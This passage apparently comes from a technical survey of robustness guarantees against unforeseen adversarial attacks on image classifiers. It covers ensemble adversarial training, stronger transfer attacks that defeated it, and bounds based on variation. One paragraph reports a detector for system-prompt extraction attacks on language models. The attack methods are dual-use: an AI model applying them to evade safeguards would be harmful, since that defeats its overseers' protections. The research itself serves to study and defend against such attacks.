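The error on such examples can also fall because the attack has become weaker. When Tramèr and colleagues ran a single-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, an undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the resulting images. When they ran the same attack on an adversarially trained Inception v3, the undefended model misclassified 31.1%.

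The theorem still applies as long as the developer computes the training error in the bound from clean images and attacks on the fixed pre-trained models. Training itself may use any examples, because the bound holds for every model in H, however the developer found it. The training error in the bound then does not directly measure performance against attacks on the final model, which are treated as another possible A*.

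A separate problem is that training on more attacks can make the bound worse, because the bound depends on their average distance from A*. In the numerical example from the previous section, the bound is 0.11 if all 100,000 training examples come from one attack at a distance of 0.05 from A*. If the developer instead divides the examples equally among that attack and three others at a distance of 0.6, the average distance rises to about 0.46 and the bound to 0.52, even with the model's error still at 3% on each attack.

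Applying the bound to each attack separately, as before, gives about 0.14 for the nearest attack, even though it has only 25,000 examples. The equal weights in Theorem 5 therefore penalise diversity, which is one of the aims of ensemble adversarial training. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues found that more diverse attacks helped only marginally, and that most of the benefit came from using attacks on other models.

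### The strongest attacker who knows only the model class

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who knows the hypothesis class H but not which model in it is the target. The attacker has the images to alter and some data similar to the target's training data. They can train models from H but cannot query the target. This attacker is very close to the non-interactive black-box attacker of Tramèr and colleagues.

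The attack is a game between a generator g, which alters images within the budget, and a classifier f from H, which tries to label the altered images correctly:

$$v=\max_g\;\min_{f\in H}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\big]$$

The random input z lets the generator alter the same image in different ways. The value v is the largest loss that a single generator can guarantee against every model in H, including the model that best resists it. An attacker who has found this generator can use it on any model in H without knowing that model's parameters.

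In this formula the attacker moves first, but an attacker who moves second, after seeing the classifier, can do at least as well. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, calls this order of play key to a practical understanding of adversarial examples. Bose and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference if the loss, the measure of perturbation size and the class H are all convex and the generator can be any function that stays within the budget. Under these conditions, H also contains a model whose loss is at most v under every permitted attack.

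A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The class of all functions is convex, and so is the class of linear classifiers with fixed features, but the class of neural networks with a fixed architecture is not. For linear classifiers and two classes, Bose and colleagues work out the best attack when each coordinate can change by at most ε. The attack shifts every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that moves the input towards the optimal classifier's decision boundary, assuming that classifier uses all the coordinates. The shifts towards the middle in the threshold example are the same attack in one dimension.

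With the 0–1 loss, a positive v in the game means that some attack causes errors for every model in H. Realisability cannot hold for that attack, so the discrepancy version of the bound, which needs a perfect model, fails. The older bound with the extra term λ remains true, but λ is then at least v.

Bose and colleagues also trained neural-network generators. Their attack raised the error rates of four CIFAR-10 networks trained with ensemble adversarial training from 13–22% on clean images to 41–52%. Error for the ResNet-18 among them rose from 16.8% to 52.2%, so the loss-class distance between clean data and this attack is at least 0.35 for the class of ResNet-18 networks, even though the attack was black-box and stayed within an ordinary budget.

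In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) removed the convexity conditions by letting the defender choose a model at random for each prediction. Their introductory example has three points on a line. Half of the data are at 0 with label −1, and a quarter each are at −1 and 1 with label +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. One assigns label +1 only to points left of −0.5, and the other assigns it only to points right of 0.5.

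An attacker who knows which classifier is in use can make it misclassify every point, by moving the +1 points to 0 and the −1 points to the side where the classifier answers +1. If the defender instead picks between the classifiers by coin toss for each input, the attacker has to guess which side to move the −1 points to, and the error rate falls to 75%. An attacker who must choose before the defender can also guarantee 75%, by moving the −1 points from 0 to the left or right at random.

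Meunier and colleagues prove that the two values are equal when the defender can randomise, given a bounded loss and a mild continuity condition. The best attack distribution chosen without seeing the defence then does as much harm as an attacker who knows the defender's probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. A* is a fixed distribution of this kind, so the bound can cover attacks as harmful as those of a much better informed attacker.

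Ensemble adversarial training, however, returns a single deterministic model. In the three-point example, seeing that model raises the attacker's success rate from 75% to 100%. No pair of deterministic choices is stable either, since the defender would switch classifiers after seeing the attack and the attacker would then switch sides. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) calls a stable pair a pure Nash equilibrium, and *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that the deterministic game doesn't always have one. Randomising has brought only modest gains so far. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks beat ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, and a mixture of two took about four times as long to train.

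In these games, the altered input keeps its original label, whether or not that label is still correct. In the three-point example, the attack moves inputs labelled −1 to exactly where the +1 inputs were, so no labelling function can be right about both. For two classes and unrestricted classifiers, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) relates such overlaps to the best robust classifier. That classifier is essentially unique if and only if some optimal attack leaves no region of positive probability where the two classes are equally likely.

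With three classes, a tiny change in the data can greatly change the error rate that the strongest attacker can force. In an example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), the attacker can move inputs from three equally likely classes to the same point. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so the lowest achievable error rate is two thirds. If one class is even slightly too far away to reach that point, the attacker can merge only the other two, and the lowest achievable error rate falls to one third.

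## How the guarantee fared against real attacks

Tramèr and colleagues tested ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet in 2017 and entered it in a public competition the same year. It did well in both, but other researchers later found ways to make attacks transfer better between models. By 2020, a transfer attack of the same size as those in the original tests caused errors on at least about 78% of images for every network Tramèr's team had trained this way.

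### How single-step training failed

The method responded to an earlier defence that was weaker than it had seemed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained an Inception v3 network on a single-step attack that works like FGSM but moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The network resisted this attack, and multi-step attacks rarely transferred between models, so the three researchers concluded that the network would also resist black-box attackers.

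As the first section described, the network had instead learned to weaken the attack by curving its loss surface until the gradient near each image was a poor guide to raising the loss. Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the single-step attack with a multi-step one on 1,000 test images. The single-step attack achieved about 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the defended network. The gradient was larger on average in the defended network, but the changes computed from it had almost nothing in common with those of the multi-step attack (a cosine similarity of 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the ordinary one).

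The small random step raised the defended network's error to 64.8%, while a second gradient step in its place raised it only to 58.3%. Close to the image, following this network's gradient was therefore less effective for an attacker than moving in a random direction. On the ordinary network, the second gradient step raised the error more than the random step did, as expected.

An attacker can avoid the misleading gradients by computing the attack on another network. The single-step attack computed on an undefended Inception v4 fooled the defended network on 36.3% of images, ten percentage points more than the same attack computed on the defended network itself.

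Single-step training doesn't have to fail like this. In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper citing Wong and others, who trained on examples made by taking a random step and then a single gradient step. With well-chosen step sizes and early stopping, this gave about as much white-box robustness as multi-step training.

### Training on attacks against fixed models

Ensemble adversarial training avoids the failure of single-step training because the network can't weaken attacks computed on fixed outside models. Developers can also compute the outside models' gradients in advance for the whole training set. However, training Inception v3 took 280 passes through the data instead of 187.

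Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks this way: an Inception v3 with two fixed models, another with three, and an Inception ResNet v2 with two. They held out Inception v4 and two ResNets for the test. They ran five attack methods on each held-out model and on all three together, for a total of 20 transfer attacks, with ε = 16/256 and 10,000 random test images. The last column of the table gives the error under the most damaging of the 20.

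| Network and training | Error on clean images | Error under single-step attack on itself | Error under worst held-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
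| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with single-step training, the worst error fell from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception ResNet v2 and from 40.8% to 33.4% for the better Inception v3. The new networks were slightly less accurate on clean images and more vulnerable to white-box attacks. When those attacks used several steps, or a random step first, the new networks did about as badly as those trained with single-step attacks.

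The 20 attacks were a milder test than they might appear. Multi-step attacks and attacks with a random step transferred poorly, and attacking all three held-out models at once didn't help. The FGSM attacks did the most damage. Their source models were new to the defended networks, but the attacks themselves were similar to the single-step attack used in training, and the theorem is most favourable when training and test attacks are similar. The published results don't show how tight the bound was, though, because they leave out its first term, the error on the fixed-model attacks used in training.

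### The 2017 competition

Researchers who test their own defences also choose the attacks. To avoid this, Google Brain organised a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran them against each other. The attacks couldn't query the defences. For each batch of 100 images, the most an attack could change any pixel was chosen at random from 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels out of 255. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

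Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 placed first among 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3% against the runner-up's 89.9%. The images were easy enough that the model classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly. The team then published the model, so later entrants could compute attacks directly on its parameters.

The final round, two months later, had 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong answer, 65 that aimed for a particular one, and 107 defences. The organisers included the published model as a baseline. Its average accuracy was now 77.3%, which put it in 56th place, and under the worst attack it classified 1.9% of images correctly. Its accuracy fell partly because entrants attacked it with full knowledge of its parameters, a case in which the bound gives only a very weak guarantee.

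The winning defence put a denoising network in front of each of four classifiers, two of which were trained with ensemble adversarial training. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), its developers trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, mostly multi-step attacks on many models at once. The defence's accuracy averaged 95.3% across the competition's attacks but fell to 11.8% against the worst one. So for any model class that contains this defence, the loss-class distance between the worst attack and an equal mixture of all the attacks is at least 0.83.

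The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy ranked only 24th on average accuracy. It randomly altered each image before passing it to the published model of Tramèr and colleagues. Its accuracy averaged 87.2% and did not fall below 53.6% under any attack.

### Attacks that transfer better

Multi-step attacks were the strongest white-box attacks in 2017, but they transferred surprisingly badly to other networks. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. Two networks that learn the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each boundary has its own irregularities, and an attack that follows one network's gradient for many steps tends to exploit them. As they increased the number of steps, the attack without momentum kept fooling its source network but fooled other networks less often.

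They compare computing an adversarial example to training a model, with the source networks as the training data and transfer to a new network as generalisation. On this view, the attacker also has to generalise to something unseen, so the usual remedies for overfitting should help. One is more data, which here means attacking several networks at once. Another is momentum, which adds the gradients from earlier steps to the current one to keep the attack's direction steadier. Dong and colleagues held out each of the three ensemble-trained networks in turn and attacked six other networks together. The plain multi-step attack fooled the held-out network 10% to 19% of the time, and the version with momentum did so 23% to 40% of the time.

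Other researchers randomly resized and padded the image before each gradient calculation, for much the same reason. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) observed that defended networks relied on different parts of the image from ordinary networks, so an attack fitted to the regions an ordinary network uses would miss those a defended network uses. Their attack looks for one perturbation that works on many copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels. Calculating a gradient for every copy would be slow, so they blurred the gradient of the unshifted image instead, which has nearly the same effect. Their best attack fooled eight defences, including the three ensemble-trained networks, 82% of the time on average.

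The attack in *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the structure of the source network. A residual network is a chain of blocks. Each block adds a correction to its input, which a skip connection carries past the block unchanged. The gradient flows back through both the blocks and the skip connections. The attack shrinks the part that comes through the blocks, so it relies more on the skip connections. Wu and colleagues think this works because skip connections carry simple, low-level information about the image that different networks share.

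They then ran several attacks, each with a budget of 16 brightness levels, on the same three source networks. None of these networks shared an architecture with the targets. The table gives the share of images on which each attack fooled the ensemble-trained networks.

| Attack | Inception v3, two fixed models | Inception v3, three fixed models | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.6% | 32.7% | 23.5% |
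| Momentum | 54.7% | 50.2% | 39.3% |
| Random resizing | 65.3% | 57.5% | 46.4% |
| Skip connections | 66.1% | 62.2% | 51.2% |
| Blurred gradient | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Blurred gradient and skip connections | 87.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

In their April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues reported this result against their own method, with an error rate of at least 78% for all their models. They added that ensemble adversarial training still helps against the newer attacks. Figures from Wu and colleagues support this: an attack using random resizing fooled an undefended Inception ResNet v2 on 81% of images, compared with 46% for the ensemble-trained one. By the time of the note, however, other researchers had trained ImageNet networks on multi-step attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote that this superseded their results.

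### The distance between old and new attacks

The loss-class distance between two attacks is at least the change in error rate for any one model in H, so these error rates give a lower limit on it. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 had an error rate of 27.0% under the worst of the original 20 attacks and about 77.8% under the strongest attack in the table above. The distance between those two attacks is therefore at least about 0.51 for the class of Inception ResNet v2 networks. The same calculation for the two Inception v3 networks gives 0.54 and 0.52.

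This compares two studies that used different images. Wu and colleagues kept only images that all their source networks classified correctly when clean, whereas Tramèr and colleagues took random ones. The images Wu and colleagues kept should be easier for the target too, so the true distance is probably larger. The table also allows a comparison within one study, since PGD was one of the five methods Tramèr and colleagues tested. With the same images, source networks and budget, the error of Inception ResNet v2 rises from 23.5% under PGD to 77.8% under the combined attack, a distance of at least 0.54.

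The bound uses the new attack's distance from the training attacks, not from the held-out ones. This distance can't be calculated exactly because the training errors are missing, but a network should do at least as well on attacks it trained on as on the worst held-out one. If so, the new attack is also at least about 0.5 away from the training attacks. At a distance of 0.5, the bound allows a 50% error rate even for a model that makes no training errors, before adding any penalty for the size of the model class. For networks this large, that penalty alone makes the bound vacuous.

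The new attacks didn't contradict the corrected theorem. Its informal version covers future attacks that are not "much stronger" than the training attacks, and these were much stronger. The episode is still awkward for the theory because the attackers stayed within the threat model. They had no access to the target's parameters, sent it no queries and kept to essentially the same budget. A developer in 2017 could have specified all of these conditions and still not have known the discrepancy distance, because the attack that made it large didn't exist yet. Testing on 20 held-out attacks couldn't reveal it either, since all 20 used the methods of the time.

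### Newer defences and newer tests

At least one later defence also trains on attacks against fixed models. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume a weaker attacker, who can download a public model and compute an attack on it but cannot train a model or send the target many queries. Their defence trains on clean images and on attacks against three or four public models. It never uses attacks on the network being trained, so the training attacks stay fixed, as the theorem requires. They found that how a public model had been trained mattered most for the defence, so they chose one ordinary model, one trained to resist blur and similar corruptions, and one or two trained on adversarial examples.

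The defence was tested against attacks from 24 public models using 11 methods. Under the worst combination of model and method, it classified about 62% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture. On clean images its accuracy was 78.6%, less than two percentage points below that of an undefended network. These results are far better than those of ensemble adversarial training, but they depend on the narrower threat model. Restricting the attacker to public models and known methods in effect assumes that A* lies close to the training attacks. The history of the earlier networks is a reason to doubt that this will hold for methods nobody has invented yet.

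Networks trained on multi-step attacks have held up better against transfer attacks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks against two ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, one undefended and one adversarially trained. The budget was ε = 4/255, and an attack succeeded if it changed the network's answer. LGV, one of the leading transfer attacks, succeeded on 90.1% of images against the undefended network and 2.9% against the trained one. No attack exceeded 17% against the trained network, and the most successful was Square, which relies on queries instead of transfer. Even at ε = 16/255, no pure transfer attack exceeded 20% against it. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 78% above, because each transfer attack used a single ordinary source network and the combined attack of Wu and colleagues wasn't tested.

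A particular model can still perform well when the distance is large, as with the network-traffic classifiers in the second section. The undefended network fails on LGV, so the distance between LGV and clean images is large for the whole class of ResNet-50 networks, yet the trained network's predictions hardly change.

An attacker who expects a robust target can do better by computing the attack on a robust source network. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust networks tested, a transfer attack called GHOST succeeded 0.5% of the time from an ordinary source and 8.2% from a robust one. Against an undefended ResNet-50, it succeeded 49.4% of the time from the ordinary source and 18.0% from the robust one. Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks resemble each other more than they resemble those of ordinary networks, even across very different architectures. Neither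 version of GHOST is stronger against every target, so "much stronger" in the informal theorem has a clear meaning only for a given model, or as a maximum over all models.

The rankings of defences also changed. A defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one came second of nine against AutoAttack, the standard white-box battery. Against several of the transfer attacks, it did worse than older networks with plain adversarial training, probably because those attacks were generated on ordinary networks like the one inside it. Still, no black-box attack came close to AutoAttack, which succeeded on 26% of images for Swin-L. The best black-box attack, a hybrid that combined robust sources with queries, succeeded on 12.6%.

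Low attack success rates can reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. Djilani and colleagues reduced the risk from unverified code by using each attack's original code.

Researchers have also held out whole families of attacks on language models. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector for prompts that try to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. In each round, AdvGuard was trained on three of four attack families and tested on about 2,000 prompts, half of them attacks from the fourth. It caught every attack from three of the families and 99.9% from the other, and flagged no harmless prompts.

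With no misses among about 1,000 attacks, the true miss rate for a family is below 0.3% at 95% confidence, a far tighter limit than the bound could give. But attacks in all four families have the same goal, so the detector may have learned something they share, much as the spam filters in the first section coped with new disguises of a familiar type. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks with a different aim. It doesn't even show that the four families are close in the theorem's sense, since another detector of the same design might do well on three and fail on the fourth.

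## Bounds that compare sets of allowed perturbations

A guarantee for every perturbation within the budget would have covered the later transfer attacks that defeated the ensemble-trained networks. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) prove a bound of this kind, which compares the set of perturbations used in training with a larger set that the attacker may use.

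### Source and target threat models

In their paper, a threat model is just a rule that gives each input x a set N(x) of permitted versions, which always includes x itself. The risk of a model h under N is its expected loss on the worst permitted version:

$$R_N(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}L(h(x'),y)\Big]$$

The developer trains on the source threat model S, and the attacker uses the target threat model T. If T lies inside S, the risk under T is at most the risk under S. Dai and colleagues call the adversary unforeseen if T is strictly larger than S. This condition excludes few cases, because T can combine S with a new attack. For example, if the training attack changes brightness and the new attack bends the image, T can include both, and a guarantee for T covers the new attack.

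The developer can measure only the empirical risk under S. Its gap from the risk under T has two parts:

$$R_T(h)-\hat R_S(h)=\underbrace{R_T(h)-R_S(h)}_{\text{threat-model gap}}+\underbrace{R_S(h)-\hat R_S(h)}_{\text{sample gap}}$$

More training images shrink the sample gap, which earlier researchers had already bounded. They do nothing to the threat-model gap for a given model.

### Variation

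A network can be split into a feature extractor φ, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into a score for each class. The variation of φ over a threat model N is the largest distance between the features of two permitted versions of the same input, averaged over inputs:

$$V(\varphi,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|\varphi(x_1)-\varphi(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

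A function is Lipschitz with constant c if its output never changes by more than c times the change in its input. Let ρ be such a constant for the loss and σ one for g. Theorem 4.2 of Dai and colleagues then amounts to

$$R_T(h)-R_S(h)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(\varphi,T)$$

The proof looks at one example at a time:

1. Let x₁ be the worst version in T(x) and x₂ any version in S(x). The worst loss in S(x) is at least the loss at x₂, so the gap on this example is at most the loss at x₁ minus the loss at x₂.
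2. That difference is at most ρ times the distance between the model's outputs at x₁ and x₂.
3. The distance between the outputs is at most σ times the distance between the features.
4. Both versions lie in T(x), because T contains S. The distance between their features is therefore at most the largest distance in T(x), and averaging over examples gives the theorem.

The right-hand side depends only on the trained model, whereas the discrepancy depends on the worst pair of models in H. The proof also doesn't require realisability.

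A linear example shows how loose the bound can be. Each input has two coordinates, x = (x₁, x₂), where subscripts now mark coordinates. The features are φ(x) = (2x₁, x₂), and g returns the first feature, with a positive output meaning class +1. The first coordinate is 0.5 for every input of class +1 and −0.5 for every input of class −1. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·output), so ρ and σ are both 1. The source allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.1, and the target allows up to 0.3.

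Without an attack, every output has the correct sign and magnitude 1, so the loss is zero. The source attack can reduce the output to 0.8, for a loss of 0.2, and the target attack can reduce it to 0.4, for a loss of 0.6. The true gap between the losses is therefore 0.4. But the target attack can move the first feature by 0.6 in either direction, so the variation is 1.2, three times the gap.

Step 1 allows any version in S, so better choices give tighter bounds. Using the original input halves the bound to 0.6. In an appendix, Dai and colleagues choose the version in S whose features are nearest to those of the worst version in T. The resulting bound uses the directed Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from features of versions in T to the nearest features of versions in S. In the example this is 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4, which equals the true gap. Unlike the variation, it is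 also zero when S and T are the same.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to error rates, because the 0–1 loss is discontinuous and so has no Lipschitz constant. But a bound on the average hinge loss also bounds the error rate, since the hinge loss is at least 1 for every wrong answer. In the example, adding the variation to the source loss of 0.2 gives an upper bound of 140% on the error rate, and the Hausdorff version gives 60%, although the model makes no errors under the target attack.

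### Expansion functions

Nobody can calculate the target variation without knowing the target. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, which converts source variation into a limit on target variation. It must increase, be at least z at every z, fall to zero as z does, and satisfy

$$V(\varphi,T)\le s\big(V(\varphi,S)\big)\quad\text{for every feature extractor }\varphi\text{ in the class}$$

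The gap is then at most ρσ·s(V(φ, S)). A developer can reduce this by lowering the source variation, without knowing either T or s.

When φ is linear and only the radius changes, the variation scales with the radius. The target radius in the example is three times the source radius, so s(z) = 3z works. An expansion function may not exist when the target allows a new kind of change. Suppose the source can change only the first coordinate, by up to 0.1, while the target can change either coordinate by that amount. The extractor φ(x) = 100x₂ then has a variation of 0 over the source and 20 over the target. Since s(0) must be 0, no expansion function can bound the target variation.

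For linear extractors, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists when the source limits one norm of the perturbation and the target adds a limit on another. The one condition is a fixed limit on the ratio between the most and the least that φ can stretch an input. This rules out extractors that discard one direction and magnify another.

No such result exists for neural networks, and the assumption is false for a rich enough class. Suppose the target can turn some share of the inputs into images that the source can't produce from any input. An extractor that outputs 0 on everything the source can produce and 1 on everything else has zero source variation and positive target variation. The class of all functions contains this extractor, and large networks may approximate it. Theorem 4.2 avoids a maximum over the model class, but the expansion function reintroduces it,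 so the problem is the same as with the discrepancy and the rounding attack.

The assumption could still hold for the networks that training produces. For each source threat model, Dai and colleagues measured variation on 315 snapshots of ResNet-18 networks taken during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In all four source-target pairs they plotted, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above every point. However, drawing this line requires running the target attack, so it provides little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried.

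They also used such lines to predict the loss under the target. One network had a source loss of 0.93 and a variation of 4.90 when each pixel could change by 8/255. The predicted limit for twice that budget was 12.85, and the measured loss was 2.44. For a network trained to have low variation, the predicted limit was 3.64 and the measured loss was 1.76. Both predictions are useless as guarantees, because the loss is cross-entropy and a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30 under any attack.

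Only two of the twelve predictions are below 2.30, and both are lower than the measured losses. They are 1.91 and 1.16, for a doubled Euclidean budget, where the measured losses are 1.93 and 1.51. A valid upper bound can't be lower than the true loss, so the fitted line or one of the measurements must be an underestimate. The variation may well be underestimated, because a gradient search may miss the maximum.

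### Training for low variation

Even a loose bound can suggest a useful training method. Variation regularisation adds the source variation to the usual adversarial training objective, with a weight λ:

$$\min_{g,\varphi}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(g(\varphi(x')),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

The method estimates the new term by taking two randomly altered copies of each image and using PGD to push their features apart. In the main experiments, φ was the whole network, so the features were its logits, or class scores. This choice fixes σ at 1. Otherwise, halving the features and doubling the weights in g would halve the variation without changing any prediction.

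Dai and colleagues trained networks on one attack and tested them on larger budgets, on StAdv (which bends an image by shifting its pixels slightly) and on a recolouring attack. Each cell of the table gives accuracy without the regularisation, then with it. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all of these attacks and the training attack. ImageNette is a ten-class part of ImageNet.

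| Data and network | Limit in training | Clean images | Training attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Euclidean length | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | each pixel | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | each pixel | 85.9% → 72.7% | 49.9% → 49.9% | 1.1% → 14.7% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | each pixel | 80.6% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 50.8% | 25.7% → 31.8% |
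| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | each pixel | 54.9% → 49.0% | 22.7% → 25.0% | 2.4% → 3.5% |

The largest gain was against StAdv, where accuracy rose from 0.8% to 34.4% for the first network in the table. The regularisation clearly helps against attacks that the network never trained on, but the combined scores on CIFAR-10 are still poor. A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10% under any attack. With regularisation, the wide network's combined score is less than five points above that, and its clean accuracy fell by 13 points.

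The gains also depend on the training attack. Perceptual adversarial training limits changes to an image using a measure of how different the original and changed images look to people. With a small perceptual budget, variation regularisation raised combined accuracy on a similar set of attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. With twice the budget, combined accuracy was 27.8% without the regularisation and one percentage point higher with it.

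### Attacks that arrive over time

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer can update a deployed model as new attacks are discovered. The developer first trains the model on the known attacks, then fine-tunes it whenever a new one appears. The aim is to keep the worst-case loss over all known attacks low, with a higher loss allowed during a short grace period after each discovery.

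Their bound compares two attacks, numbered so that the first causes the higher risk. Neither set of perturbations has to contain the other. Let dⱼ(x) be the furthest that attack j can move the logits from those of the original image x. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then for n examples that the model did not train on, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_1(h)-R_2(h)\le\frac{\rho}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

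The proof resembles that of Theorem 4.2. Hoeffding's inequality replaces the expected gap with an average over the sample, and the Lipschitz constant converts losses into distances between logits. The triangle inequality then gives a bound in terms of two distances, both measured from the original image. With 10,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is only about 0.016.

The term d₂ is unnecessary if the second attack can leave an image unchanged, as attacks with a budget normally can. The risk under that attack is then at least the risk on clean images, and the first attack raises the clean risk by at most ρ times the average of d₁. So the bound depends on the more damaging attack, which is usually the new one. Keeping logits steady under a known attack helps only if it also keeps them steady under the new attack, which is the same assumption that underlies the expansion function.

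Dai and colleagues penalise the distance d for the attack in use, both in the initial training and in fine-tuning. In their main test on CIFAR-10, they first trained a WideResNet-28-10 on perturbations of limited Euclidean length, then exposed it to StAdv, changes to every pixel, and recolouring, in that order. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone reduced accuracy on the original attack from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty, and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it.

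The next table compares ways of handling all four attacks. The hours for fine-tuning include the initial training.

| Method | Clean images | Average over attacks | All attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch, worst attack for each image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| Train from scratch, random attack for each batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| Fine-tune, worst attack for each image | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
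| Fine-tune, one sampled attack for each batch | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| Fine-tune, one sampled attack, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

The penalty adds 5.5 points of combined accuracy to the method that samples one attack per batch. It also adds 11 hours of training, mostly because it doubles the initial training time. Fine-tuning on the worst attack without the penalty takes as long and has slightly higher combined accuracy, but it does worse on clean images and on average. On ImageNette and CIFAR-100, training from scratch worked better than fine-tuning.

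After initial training on only one of the four attacks, the network reached 31.3% combined accuracy with the penalty and 1.2% without it. Unregularised fine-tuning reached 29.4%, even after training on all four. Fine-tuning the regularised network on StAdv and the original attack then cut its combined accuracy to 15.3%, mainly because it lost resistance to attacks that change every pixel. Training on one attack can therefore undo protection against another that the developer hasn't yet encountered.

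*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) combines several specialised networks but still names forgetting and the large differences between attacks as obstacles.

### Learning from an attacker who answers queries

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) makes no assumption about how the source and target sets are related. The learner doesn't know which perturbations are permitted but can query an attacker. In the strongest version, the attacker is a perfect oracle. Given a model and a labelled example, it either returns a permitted perturbation that makes the model misclassify the example or confirms that none exists.

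The basic algorithm is a form of adversarial training for two-class problems, and it assumes that some model in H makes no errors on any permitted version:

1. Send the current model to the oracle with each training example in turn.
2. Whenever the oracle returns a misclassified version, add it with the correct label and update the model.
3. Stop when the oracle finds no errors in a complete pass through the data.

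The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension of H, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time. For 1,024 thresholds on a line, it is 10. The learner always uses the middle one of the thresholds that are still possible, so each mistake rules out about half of them. If the Littlestone dimension is ℓ, the algorithm makes at most ℓ updates. To get a worst-case error rate of at most α with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of examples of order

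$$\frac{\ell+\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha}$$

and about ℓ queries for each example. This guarantee covers every perturbation in the unknown set.

The Littlestone dimension is infinite for the class of all thresholds on a continuous line. Montasser and colleagues prove that when the dimension is infinite, no learner with a perfect oracle can succeed for every perturbation set. For a two-class ResNet-18 with 32-bit weights, the dimension is at most 374 million, because each mistake can rule out half the possible networks. If the dimension were that large, reaching an error rate of 10% would take about 3.7 billion images, ignoring constants.

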